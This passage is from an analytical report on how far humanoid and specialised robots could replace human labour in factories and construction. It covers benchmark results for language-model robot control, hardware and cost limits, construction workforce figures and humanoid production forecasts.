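Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*, considers a ratio of fifty or more robots per supervisor workable. Shaun Edwards is chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling robots, and so has an interest in how humanoids compare with specialised machines. The article puts the best humanoid demonstrations of parcel sorting at around 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions, against 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised machines. At those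 rates, a humanoid would do between a third and three quarters as much as a specialised machine. Edwards gives no rate for human sorters, and no factory operator appears to have published a humanoid's hourly output next to a person's on the same job.

### Tests of more varied work

Loading one type of fixture all day is unusually uniform work. Several recent tests cover a wider range of tasks. Many of the best results come from general-purpose language models, which can now control a robot by writing code or specifying where its gripper should go.

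In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes, and then attempted each task ten times in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

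Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor correctly every time, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation test. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

Tests on physical robots give lower scores. The robotics company XDOF had two-armed machines attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time on average, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, a task that models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts.

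In another test with real robots, the best language model succeeds in only one in ten attempts at the hardest tasks, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations. Including failed attempts, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees, so a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50. That is $230 an hour, five times what an American manufacturing worker costs an employer and far above the $10 an hour that Todd allowed for AI control. If the robot works at a third of human speed, the fees would have to fall 15-fold to match the worker's cost, even if the robot never failed and its hardware were free. At the threefold yearly fall that Todd assumes, this would take about two and a half years.

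But progress has been very fast. Playground compares systems by their odds of outscoring π0, the best robot-control model in its rankings in October 2024. The top system's odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. If the faster pace lasts another year, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace. The faster projection is uncertain because it extends three months of data by a year, and most of the recent jump came from two models that appeared within about a week of each other.

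### A range for effectiveness

None of these tests measures effectiveness directly, but we can estimate it roughly with a few assumptions. If a person needs about a minute for one of the hardest tasks, a robot that takes three minutes works at a third of human speed. A third is also a reasonable guess for XDOF's tasks. We can use success rates as the share of the job robots do without help, although this overstates their share because someone also has to notice the failures and clear up after them.

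| Work | Speed relative to a human | Share done without help | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading sheet metal as the whole job | 0.56 | 0.9 (assumed) | 0.50 |
| Loading sheet metal as half of a more varied job | 0.56 | 0.45 (assumed) | 0.25 |
| XDOF's 16 handling tasks | 0.33 (assumed) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Hardest tasks on real robots | 0.33 (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.03 |

No firm would buy a robot for the kind of work in the last row, so a plausible range for humanoids in actual use is 0.1 to 0.5, with about 0.2 for a mixed manual job. None of these trials supports 0.8 for a humanoid. A fixed industrial arm can exceed 1 at its own station because it works faster than a person and rarely needs help.

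A humanoid working the same shifts as Figure's robot would run for about 2,500 hours a year and do the work of 0.13 to 0.65 of a full-time worker.

### Control software and scarce training data

Robots are slow partly because the models that control them are large. Most modern systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Google researchers built the first one by further training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The largest version could issue only one to three commands a second, far too few to catch a slipping part.

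GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the same weakness to a greater degree. Williams reports that it paused for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that it was "not very useful" at present, though its ability had shocked people in the field. Many developers therefore divide the work between a slow model that plans and a fast one that moves the limbs. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, one model kept track of the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

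Fast controllers need examples of movement, which are scarce. A language model can train on text that people have already written, but nobody has been recording the forces and joint positions of ordinary manual work. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes the main ways to collect such data. Google once ran an "arm farm", where robots attempted tasks around the clock. Other groups have people steer robots through a task many times, or do the task themselves while holding a robot's gripper. All these methods collect data in real time, and a failed attempt can break something.

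Developers train the largest models for robot manipulation with roughly 1 per cent of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields, according to an Epoch AI finding cited by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker. They could afford far more, so the limit is probably a shortage of training data. That shortage could ease quickly, because every working robot can record what it does. Robots that need frequent correction may supply the most useful examples, which gives sellers a reason to place them in factories before they save any labour.

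Developers also need less new data for each machine than they used to. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind can adapt its smaller model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. It also acknowledges that the company's robots still need to be faster and more precise to reach human dexterity.

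### Why simulation has not filled the gap

A simulator could in principle provide unlimited practice at no risk. Simulation works well for walking, where only a few contacts between foot and floor matter and engineers know the shape and weight of every part of the robot. Gripping is harder to simulate because whether a bolt turns or slips depends on friction, tiny differences in shape and how much the fingertips deform. A small error in any of these can reverse the simulated result. If the simulator's friction is wrong, the robot may learn a grip that fails on real metal.

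Inference Magazine notes that researchers have taught robots very simple tasks with synthetic data, but realistic environments for complicated tasks are hard to build. Models that generate video of a plausible world might help with planning and coarse movements sooner than with fine motor control. Williams expects roboticists to use language models such as Astra to write new simulations and training data. This might speed up progress considerably, even if the language models never control robots in factories.

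### Hands, touch and flexible materials

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Inference Magazine compares this with two robot hands, one with 17 touch sensors and the other with 94. A person tightening a nut behind a panel, where a camera can't see, can feel when the thread has caught.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that this difference will keep today's humanoids from becoming dexterous. In Brooks's view, no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity, and current training methods do not try to reproduce the sense of touch on which human skill depends. More of the same data would not help if it leaves out the signals that matter. The usual reply is that machines can use different senses from ours. Self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure and infrared sensors.

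Robot hands are also weak. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms and the five-fingered Shadow hand 4 kilograms. This is mainly because electric motors lose much of their force and turn more of their power into heat when engineers shrink them to fit a finger or forearm. Gears restore some force but add weight and make the finger slower to react. Figure had this problem at BMW, where its robot's forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure blames tight packaging, heat and the number of movements the wrist has to make.

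Simple grippers often do better than five-fingered hands. The minor website gmagazine reports that Gemini Robotics 2 had success rates of 32 to 40 per cent when controlling a humanoid with five-fingered hands on jobs such as screwing in a light bulb, and 74 to 90 per cent when controlling an arm with two-fingered grippers. The tasks differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the hand, but they suggest that a factory would choose grippers wherever it could.

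Cloth, cable and other limp materials are a separate problem because they change shape as the robot handles them. Binder considers wiring vehicles and machines the main routine factory work that is still hard to automate. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can lay out a complete cable bundle, and laboratory robots are only starting to press single wires into clips. The T-shirt and laundry results fit this pattern. Binder expects robots to improve because much of the difficulty is predicting how an object will move, and video models are getting better at that.

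Robots have improved sharply at other contact tasks within one generation of software. Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 93 per cent of the time at closing a toolbox lid and 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0 per cent on both for an earlier model, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report on Google DeepMind's results. Its speed rose by only 20 to 30 per cent. At that rate, a robot working at a third of human speed would need four to six more such improvements to match a human.

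### Batteries, wear and the cost of installation

A robot that handles parts well may still be a poor worker if it often stops for charging or repairs. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee describes the typical prototype as running for an hour or two on a battery and needing repairs after a few days. If such a robot ran for two hours and then charged for one, it would be idle a third of the time. Swapping batteries can avoid this charging time fairly easily.

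Wear is more serious. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down. Suppose each repair takes a technician eight hours. A robot that runs 50 hours a week at an effectiveness of 0.5 does the work a human would do in 25 hours, so repairs cancel about a third of the gain. At an effectiveness of 0.1, it does only five hours' worth, less than the repair takes.

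Figure reports minimal hardware failures over its 1,250 hours at BMW, which would be much better than Lee's example, but it doesn't say how many there were. The trial was also short, since a robot running 6,000 hours a year would pass 1,250 hours in its eleventh week.

Installation adds to the cost even when the hardware is reliable. Engineers have to plan everything a conventional arm does, and Binder notes that this work costs several times as much as the arm, so firms have mostly automated high-volume jobs that vary little. A robot that could work out the task from a spoken instruction and a few demonstrations would remove much of this expense. Humanoids would also save on rebuilding the workplace, but many are expensive to buy.

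Edwards reports that one leading developer's cost is several hundred thousand dollars per robot. A humanoid that costs $300,000, has an effectiveness of 0.5 and works 2,500 hours a year would replace labour worth about $58,000 a year at American manufacturing costs. It would take more than five years to pay for itself, not counting repairs and the cost of running the AI. Working 6,000 hours a year would shorten this to a little over two years, which explains why Edwards thinks only factories with several shifts can justify one. Those factories can often get more output for the same money from a specialised machine. A Unitree G1 lists at $13,500, but Edwards says that cheap Chinese humanoids have fewer capabilities, and US regulators have moved to ban their import.

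### Rare situations that still need a person

Small error rates add up over long jobs. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a task takes 300 decisions and the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 5 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that rises to 74 per cent. Robots can recover from many mistakes, so real results are better, but some mistakes jam a machine or damage a part.

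In Lee's experience of reporting on self-driving cars, the last fraction of cases takes the longest to solve and is the hardest to forecast. Ten years ago, the robotaxi company Waymo's software already handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly. People expected to extrapolate from there to 99.99 per cent, but it was very hard to predict how long that would take. Lee also cites Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed to work well on a university campus six years ago. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits slowed their spread.

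Binder thinks exceptions in factories will stop mattering much once AI is capable enough. A process that runs correctly 99.9 per cent of the time is good enough if the controller can detect the exceptions and direct robot arms to deal with them. A more powerful model could take over to handle exceptions, while cheaper software ran the routine work. This works for a dropped part that an arm can reach, but not for a broken gearbox at a site where no robot can replace it.

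### How much industrial work needs hands

These weaknesses matter less for jobs that require no dexterity. The earlier estimates of how much work robots might remain unable to do came from Binder's breakdown of heavy industry. That breakdown uses O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation, and weights each activity by the number of people who perform it.

| Kind of task | Share of the work | What replaces the person |
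|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, coordination and other remote work, or work nobody would need | A little over half | Software, or nothing |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | A robot body |
| Looking at or measuring something | 8% | Sensors, drones or small mobile robots |
| Driving vehicles and operating machines | 6% | Sensors and controls added to the machine |

The remote tasks are mostly routine record-keeping and coordination, in jobs that are less likely to require a degree than US jobs overall. Factory work is the easiest manual work to automate because engineers can remove variation by redesigning the production line. Installation, maintenance and repair, which make up about 6 per cent of all the work, are the hardest because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

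Redesign can shrink that 6 per cent. Builders can assemble a whole electrical room in a factory and deliver it as one unit, and technicians can swap a faulty module instead of repairing it in place, as airlines and data centres already do. Binder guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, with AI as capable as a person, a few per cent of tasks would be impossible and a larger share would be possible but awkward. Most of the impossible ones would involve working by feel where neither a person nor a camera can see, routing cables, or very fine handling.

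The categories are Binder's own judgements of what kind of machine each task needs. They don't show whether anyone can build a good one. For construction sites, Binder relies on the general observation that the remaining manual work is coarse and heavy, rather than grading each task.

### Control or the body as the main limit

Binder and Ajeya Cotra think control holds robots back more than hardware does. Cotra compares humanoids with self-driving cars, where the vehicle was ready long before the software. Lee thinks robots' bodies are also far from adequate, and considers durability and repair costs as important as hands.

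Cotra and Lee accordingly differ on when AI could keep running and expanding its own factories, mines and power plants if every human died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with a less than 10 per cent chance in the next 20.

Teleoperation can help separate the two causes. If a robot can do a task when a person steers it but not when software does, its hardware is good enough and the software is the obstacle. In a demonstration for the *Wall Street Journal*, a remote operator wearing a headset had NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X, load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. The language models that Artificial Analysis tested almost always failed to load a dishwasher with a simulated robot. That robot had different hands from NEO's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better software could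 do much more with existing hardware.

The operator was slow and clumsy, though, and it is hard to tell whether the robot or the headset was the cause. Teleoperation therefore shows only the minimum that a robot's body can do. Binder also points out that the published demonstrations include no heavy or forceful work, such as digging or using power tools. Binder regards this as a choice by companies that want to sell safe robots for homes, since industrial arms can already lift up to 2,300 kilograms.

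People farm, weld and do construction work with split hooks, which are simple artificial hands with almost no sense of touch. A split hook has two rigid fingers that the wearer opens with a cable. People whose fingertips have lost all feeling grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. Both cases are evidence against the idea that manual work requires thousands of touch receptors. They are weaker evidence about humanoids as a whole, because a person with a hook still has human shoulders, human balance and a body that heals.

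Results from robots without a good sense of touch also weaken Brooks's argument. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household challenges, the "Humanoid Olympic Games", that seemed beyond the systems of the time. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set a harder list, which robots had not yet completed when Binder wrote.

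Inference Magazine, whose position is closer to Lee's, argues that even with perfect software, present hardware could not do every human task. It says better motors and sensors require physical experiments, because a simulation cannot fully show how, for example, an artificial skin will hold up under a month of heavy use. One reader replied that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, so AI that far surpassed people should do at least as well, which would make robotics no harder than teleoperation. The reply is convincing for tasks that a teleoperated robot can already do, but it does not address hardware limits such as weak forearms that wear out.

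Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would expect a longer wait for capable robots if general-purpose control stopped improving, and would like to see graphs of hand quality and humanoid production. It would also help to know whether a great hand is beyond present knowledge or just unprofitable (would $100 million be enough to develop one?), and how much work machines take over in chip plants and power production in the next few years. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their price and how easily owners can repair them. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade Lee even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs.

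So far, control is easily passing Cotra's test, with XDOF's success rate doubling in two months. The evidence on Lee's test is mixed. Unitree's output and prices are moving in the direction that would prove Lee wrong, but most humanoids still do specialised work or need a remote operator. Manufacturers have published almost nothing about how often their robots break down or what repairs cost.

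## Construction work and the robots now doing it

Most of the robots on building sites are machines that do one job, such as digging trenches or tying steel bars, and few are humanoids. Together they do a tiny share of the industry's work. How much more they would have to do to measurably accelerate progress depends on how many people work in construction.

### How many people build

American construction firms had 8.37 million people on their payrolls in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This excludes self-employed people whose businesses are not incorporated. The bureau also surveys households, and its *Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 363,000 construction employees, or 3.6 per cent, were out of work that month. That implies about 9.7 million were in work. This figure also excludes the unincorporated self-employed, so the full total is probably above 10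 million. Some of these people work in offices. About 7.8 million Americans have a construction or mining trade, though not all of them work for construction firms.

In China, 13.8 per cent of the 301 million rural migrant workers worked in construction in 2025, according to official survey data cited in Caixin's *China’s Rural Migrant Workers Age as Shift to Services Weighs on Pay* (2026). That is about 42 million people. The total number of Chinese construction workers is higher, because the survey covers only people from the countryside who have left farming.

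The share of China's migrant workers employed in construction fell from 19 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2023, according to Caixin's *As China's Rural Migrants Leave Construction, Those Who Stay Are Earning More* (2025). With today's number of migrants, the fall since 2021 amounts to about 16 million workers, nearly twice the American construction payroll. A property slump caused the fall, not automation. Robots could therefore reach parity with a country's builders partly because builders had left the industry, and their departure would not speed up construction.

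Construction accounts for 5 to 6 per cent of American jobs, depending on the survey. Global counts are less reliable, but if the world share is between 5 and 7 per cent, 180 to 250 million of the world's 3.6 billion workers are in construction.

Far fewer people build the factories, power plants and data centres that matter most for industrial growth. In September 2026, American firms that mainly put up industrial buildings employed 161,800 people, and those that build power plants, power lines and communication lines employed 248,600. These figures leave out most subcontractors, who do the bulk of the work. Across all non-residential building, specialist trades employ about 3.1 people for each person at a main contractor. At that ratio, industrial building employs about 660,000 people, and adding the 248,600 in power and communications brings the total to about 910,000.

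The official figures do not list data centres separately. If they make up a tenth of commercial and institutional building, their construction employs another 320,000 people, including subcontractors.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| United States, construction payrolls | 8.4 million |
| United States, employees in the household survey | 9.7 million |
| United States, industrial plant, power and data centres (estimate) | 1.2 million |
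| China, rural migrants in construction | 42 million |
| World, all construction (estimate) | 180 to 250 million |

So about a seventh of American construction workers build what an industrial expansion would need first. The same share of the world's construction workers would be around 30 million people, but the share is probably different in countries that are industrialising faster.

### Labour's share of the cost

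Vernon's 2023 essay *Rapid Construction Techniques* puts labour at half the cost of building a house, but gives no source. It also gives a range of 1,500 to 5,000 hours of work for a modern house, which allows a rough check. At $46.30 an hour, the cost of a manufacturing worker, the midpoint of 3,250 hours comes to about $150,000. That is half the total if the house costs $300,000 to build, and 38 per cent if it costs $400,000.

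A range of 40 to 50 per cent is therefore reasonable for houses. The share should be lower for a factory or power plant if the cost includes the machinery inside, because suppliers do most of the labour on that machinery before it reaches the site.

In the simple construction model, this share is a first guess for *a*, which measures how strongly output responds to labour. If *a* is 0.4 instead of 0.5, doubling output would take robots equal to 4.7 times the human workforce instead of three times. The share also limits how much money robots can save. If site labour is 40 per cent of a building's cost and robots do all of it at a quarter of the price, the building becomes 30 per cent cheaper.

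### From groundwork to equipment

An industrial building goes up in roughly five stages. The table gives the number of American specialist workers in September 2026 in the trades closest to each stage. The counts include people who work on houses and people who do repairs.

| Stage | Specialist workers | Mostly done by machine | Mostly done by hand | Robots available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | 436,900 | Digging, levelling, hauling | Work inside trenches, joining buried pipes and cables | Self-driving excavators, trenchers and pile drivers |
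| Foundations | 255,700 | Mixing, pumping and levelling concrete | Building moulds, placing and tying steel bars | Rebar-tying machines |
| Frame | 85,400 | Cutting steel off site, lifting it by crane | Catching, aligning and bolting the steel | Few for steel, bricklaying arms for masonry |
| Fitting-out | 2,751,200 | Lifting materials | Running wire, pipe and duct, hanging plasterboard | Layout printers, ceiling drills, drywall finishers |
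| Equipment installation | 171,600 | Lifting heavy machines | Aligning, connecting and testing them | No established type |

The first three stages, groundwork, foundations and framing, employ only 21 per cent of these people, and machines already do most of the heavy work there. Electricians, plumbers and heating engineers outnumber the workers in those stages by more than three to one. If robots took over all three stages and everyone they replaced retrained for the later ones, the same workforce could put up at most 27 per cent more buildings.

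The current building boom has made this imbalance worse. American electrical contractors added 50,600 jobs between October 2025 and September 2026, 40 per cent of all the jobs added in construction. An economist quoted in Contractor Supply Magazine's *Nonresidential Construction Adds 28,800 Jobs in November* (2025) attributed such hiring partly to data centres' need for electricians. In the autumn of 2026, data centres, power and factories were driving demand for builders while other kinds of construction lost jobs, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). The scarcest workers are therefore in a stage of construction where robots can do little.

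### Machines at work and the crews they need

Most published rates for construction robots come from their manufacturers, and they probably reflect favourable conditions.

Construction Robotics, an American company, said in 2015 that its bricklaying arm, SAM, could lay 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, compared with 300 to 500 for a mason. At the midpoints of these ranges, SAM does the work of two and a half masons. But one person has to supply it with bricks and mortar, and a mason has to smooth the joints. The net saving is about half a mason, plus any helpers the other masons would have needed.

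Rebar is the steel bar that reinforces concrete, and workers tie the bars together with wire wherever they cross. TyBot is a machine that ties rebar while travelling on a gantry above a bridge deck, and Advanced Construction Robotics advertises that it makes more than 1,000 ties an hour. One person supervises the machine, but people still have to place the bars.

Built Robotics, which also automates excavators, says its self-driving pile driver lets a crew of two install about 300 piles a day. It designed the machine for solar farms, where thousands of identical steel posts go into open ground. Automating an excavator saves only the driver's labour.

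Indoors, layout robots print the floor plan onto bare concrete so that each trade can see where its walls and pipes go. The company Canvas makes a machine that sprays and sands the joints between sheets of plasterboard, though workers still hang the sheets. Canvas has claimed that the machine cuts about a week of finishing to two days.

All these machines repeat one action across a large, fairly flat surface or an open site. Few independent studies have measured how much labour they save over whole projects.

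### What a faster machine does to the schedule

Suppose a factory building takes 50 weeks: six for groundwork, eight for foundations, eight for the frame, 18 for fitting-out and ten for installing equipment. Each stage starts when the one before it ends. Tying rebar takes three of the eight weeks for foundations. If a robot does it three times as fast, the tying takes one week and the whole project takes 48 weeks, a reduction of 4 per cent.

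| What becomes three times as fast | Weeks before | Weeks after | Length of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying rebar | 3 | 1 | 48 weeks |
| All groundwork | 6 | 2 | 46 weeks |
| Wiring, while plumbing takes 15 weeks alongside it | 18 | 6 | 47 weeks |
| All fitting-out | 18 | 6 | 38 weeks |

In the third row, the electricians finish 12 weeks early but the project gains only three, because the plumbers are still at work. Even an infinitely fast rebar machine would save only three weeks. Concrete still needs time to harden, and if the steel erectors have another job until the original date, the site stands empty for two weeks and the project gains nothing.

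Robots can still raise the industry's total output without shortening any one project, by freeing workers for other projects. The parity argument is about this total output. If the rebar machine needs one person where six worked before, the other five can go to another site. But they help there only if that site is short of people with their skills, and at present it is more likely to be short of electricians.

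Vernon argues that scheduling, more than the speed of any task, determines how long a house takes to build. In a competition in the early 1980s, crews built a complete house in under three hours, after a team had spent months planning it. An ordinary house takes 6 to 12 months, and its 1,500 to 5,000 hours of work average out to only 1.5 to 2.5 people on site during working hours. Much of the time, nobody is there because the next trade or the inspector has not arrived.

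Vernon's proposed solution is a robot that can switch from carpentry to plumbing by changing programs and works almost round the clock. No such robot exists yet, but Vernon estimates that a hundred of them could build most houses in a day. At full human speed, they would supply 2,400 hours of work a day, enough for a small or medium house. At an effectiveness of 0.2, closer to what humanoids now achieve on mixed manual work, they would need three to ten days. That is still far less than six months, so versatility may matter more than speed on a building site.

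### Why sites are harder than factories

Unlike a factory robot, a construction robot has to move to its work, and the building around it changes from day to day. A route that was clear on Monday may have a wall across it on Thursday. Rain, mud and dust get into joints and cameras, and the ground is rarely level.

Workers from several trades share a construction site, so a robot that needs a fence around it, as industrial arms in factories often do, blocks everyone else. Construction Briefing's *Are humanoid robots really coming to a construction work site near you?* reports that humanoids must learn to move freely and safely among workers before they can be of much use, and that they could not yet climb ladders, walk on uneven ground or use small tools as skilfully as a person.

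Specialised construction machines are also often idle, unlike a welding arm in a car plant, which has work every shift. In the 50-week example, the rebar robot works for three weeks. If moving it and setting it up takes another week, a contractor needs 12 or 13 similar projects a year, evenly spaced, to keep it busy.

Inspectors must approve wiring and pipes before anyone closes up the wall. A human crew can go to another site while it waits. Vernon notes that a crew of a hundred robots would lose money every hour it stood idle, and suggests that inspectors could travel with the crew or watch through the robots' cameras. Either would require local governments to change their rules. A wait of a few weeks for a permit hardly matters when a house takes a year to build, but it would be much longer than the construction itself if the house took a day.

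### Decades of slow productivity growth

McKinsey puts growth in construction productivity at 0.4 per cent a year from 2000 to 2022, or about 9 per cent over the whole period. Construction Briefing reports that productivity fell by 8 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Together, these figures imply growth of almost 0.9 per cent a year up to 2020, so the fall during the pandemic roughly halved the average rate for the whole period. Even 0.9 per cent is less than a third of the rate in manufacturing.

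Builders had laser levels, better cranes and computer-aided design throughout those years, but these tools did so little for output per worker that there is reason to expect robots to spread slowly. The schedule example suggests one cause, which is that a faster tool for one task has little effect when the project still has to wait for other trades. Each site is also a new workplace with a new mix of firms, so a contractor that learns to use a machine well on one project has to start again with different partners on the next.

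The opposite argument is that labour has become scarce enough to change builders' habits. Hourly wages in American construction rose by 4.3 per cent in the year to September 2026, faster than in the economy as a whole, while the number of jobseekers with construction experience fell sharply (Associated General Contractors of America, *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%*, 2026). The firms under most pressure to find workers may also be the ones best able to buy robots, since in late 2025 only contractors with yearly revenue above $100 million avoided a fall in their backlog of orders.

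Demand is uneven, though. Spending on data centres jumped in October 2026 while spending on factories fell (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). A contractor that buys a machine for one kind of building cannot count on years of steady work for it.

McKinsey told Construction Briefing that humanoids could be used on a large scale in construction in about a decade, once their price falls from $150,000–$500,000 to $20,000–$50,000. McKinsey had not calculated the payback period. A humanoid that works one shift at an effectiveness of 0.2 replaces about $17,800 of labour a year at American manufacturing costs. Excluding repairs and the cost of the AI, it would take more than eight years to pay for itself at $150,000 and less than two at $30,000. Price therefore matters as much as McKinsey suggests, but its ten-year estimate is based on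 expectations about technology and investment, not on results from building sites.

### The case that machines could finish the shell

Binder is more optimistic about the shell of a building (groundwork, foundations, frame and outer walls) if AI becomes as capable as a person at remote work. Binder argues that people already make little of the shell by hand. Developers choose flat industrial sites near transport. Excavators and bulldozers shape the ground, pumps deliver the concrete, and a laser-guided machine levels it. Builders often cast the walls of large sheds flat on the floor and tilt them upright. The remaining manual work involves large pieces and wide tolerances, and machines can supply the force.

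No general-purpose construction robot is on sale, and Binder thinks this is because nobody had software able to run one. Such a robot might be a small demolition robot with interchangeable tools, or a boom lift with arms in place of the basket that carries workers, while drones monitor the site. Self-driving trenchers and machines that weld plastic pipe already exist. No existing robot arm can survive years of weather and dirt, but Binder thinks developing one would take only ordinary engineering.

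This is plausible for digging and lifting, but less certain for joining pipes at the bottom of a wet trench. Even success would leave most construction work unchanged, because few workers build the shell.

### Moving the work into factories

Prefabrication can avoid many of these difficulties. Robots can help workers assemble a plant room or a length of pipework in a factory, and the site crew then only has to set the finished unit in place. Prefabrication also shortens the schedule, because factory workers can build the unit while another crew pours the foundations.

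Much of the work on steel frames has already moved from building sites to factories. American factories that make structural steel employed 108,100 people in September 2026, more than the 85,400 who put up steel and precast concrete on site. Over the previous 11 months, the factories had added 5,400 workers while the site contractors had lost 2,500. Prefabrication therefore moves some of the labour that robots would have to match from the construction figures to the manufacturing figures.

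Vernon expects cheap robots to move work from factories back to the building site. Builders started buying finished windows, doors and roof trusses because site labour had become expensive. Prefabrication also needs precise planning, and a late change by a customer or regulator can cancel the savings. With plenty of cheap labour on site, a crew could cut each piece to fit the last and work from simple materials such as sand, cement and pipe. Vernon thinks large projects would gain most, since interest can make up half the upfront cost of a nuclear plant that takes more than ten years to build.

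The choice between prefabrication and Vernon's method depends on how good robots become at varied work. Vernon's method needs a versatile robot, which nobody has built. As long as robots do best at repeated tasks in fixed surroundings, prefabrication has the advantage, especially for data centres and power equipment, where a company can use the same design many times.

### Installation and repair in tight spaces

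Someone still has to connect the prefabricated units, often behind a panel or above a ceiling, where they may be working by touch with one arm through a gap and no firm footing. People can push about three times as hard when they brace themselves against something solid. A robot could brace itself by clamping to the structure, but only if there is room for the clamp.

New plants could avoid some of this. Binder suggests pins that guide each module into position, connectors a machine can join, and cable routes a machine can reach, so nobody has to thread wire through a pipe. Underwater construction already uses such fittings. Existing factories and power stations have none, so their owners would have to keep people for repairs or replace equipment early.

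People who lose other jobs could do part of this work. Binder argues that AI could guide them through unfamiliar manual tasks with little training, which would help with the problem that a bricklayer can't retrain as an electrician in a week. But most of the specialist trades work in fitting-out, installation and repair, which are the tasks robots now do worst. Putting up ten times as many buildings with today's workforce would still require robots to do the great majority of those tasks.

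## How many robots there could be, and when they would match construction workers

How soon robots could do that much building work depends on how many of them factories can make. Factories still make very few of the robots that might one day do varied manual jobs. Denain and Rivière estimated production in 2025, and the doubling times below come from the trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
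|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure. It is much easier to go from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection and security. Still, humanoid makers have hardly begun to automate their production lines, so output could grow fast if the robots become useful.

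Growth has slowed only slightly in 2026. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint market research reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, shipments for the year will total about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure and implies a doubling time of just under seven months.

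These counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100, another of 22,000 from Counterpoint, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000.

Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and training-data collection, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics. If the manufacturing and logistics shares held for all nine months, industry received about 7,000 humanoids. Working 2,500 hours a year each at an effectiveness of 0.2, they would do the work of about 1,800 people.

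### Gearboxes and factories

Precision reducers are the parts most likely to run short. These gearboxes sit between a motor and a joint, and turn the fast, weak spin of a small motor into a slower, stronger one that can lift a limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, in three main types. Planetary gearboxes carry heavy loads in joints such as the thigh. Suppliers make about 3 million of these a year, and the design Denain and Rivière studied uses six, so present supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal gearboxes, which are common in elbows, because suppliers make 2 million a year and each robot uses four. The supply of strain wave gears, the compact type in wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million humanoids a year.

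The real limit is lower, because these figures are based on humanoids getting every reducer. If the recent trend continued, humanoid output would reach 500,000 a year around spring 2028. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors at 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful.

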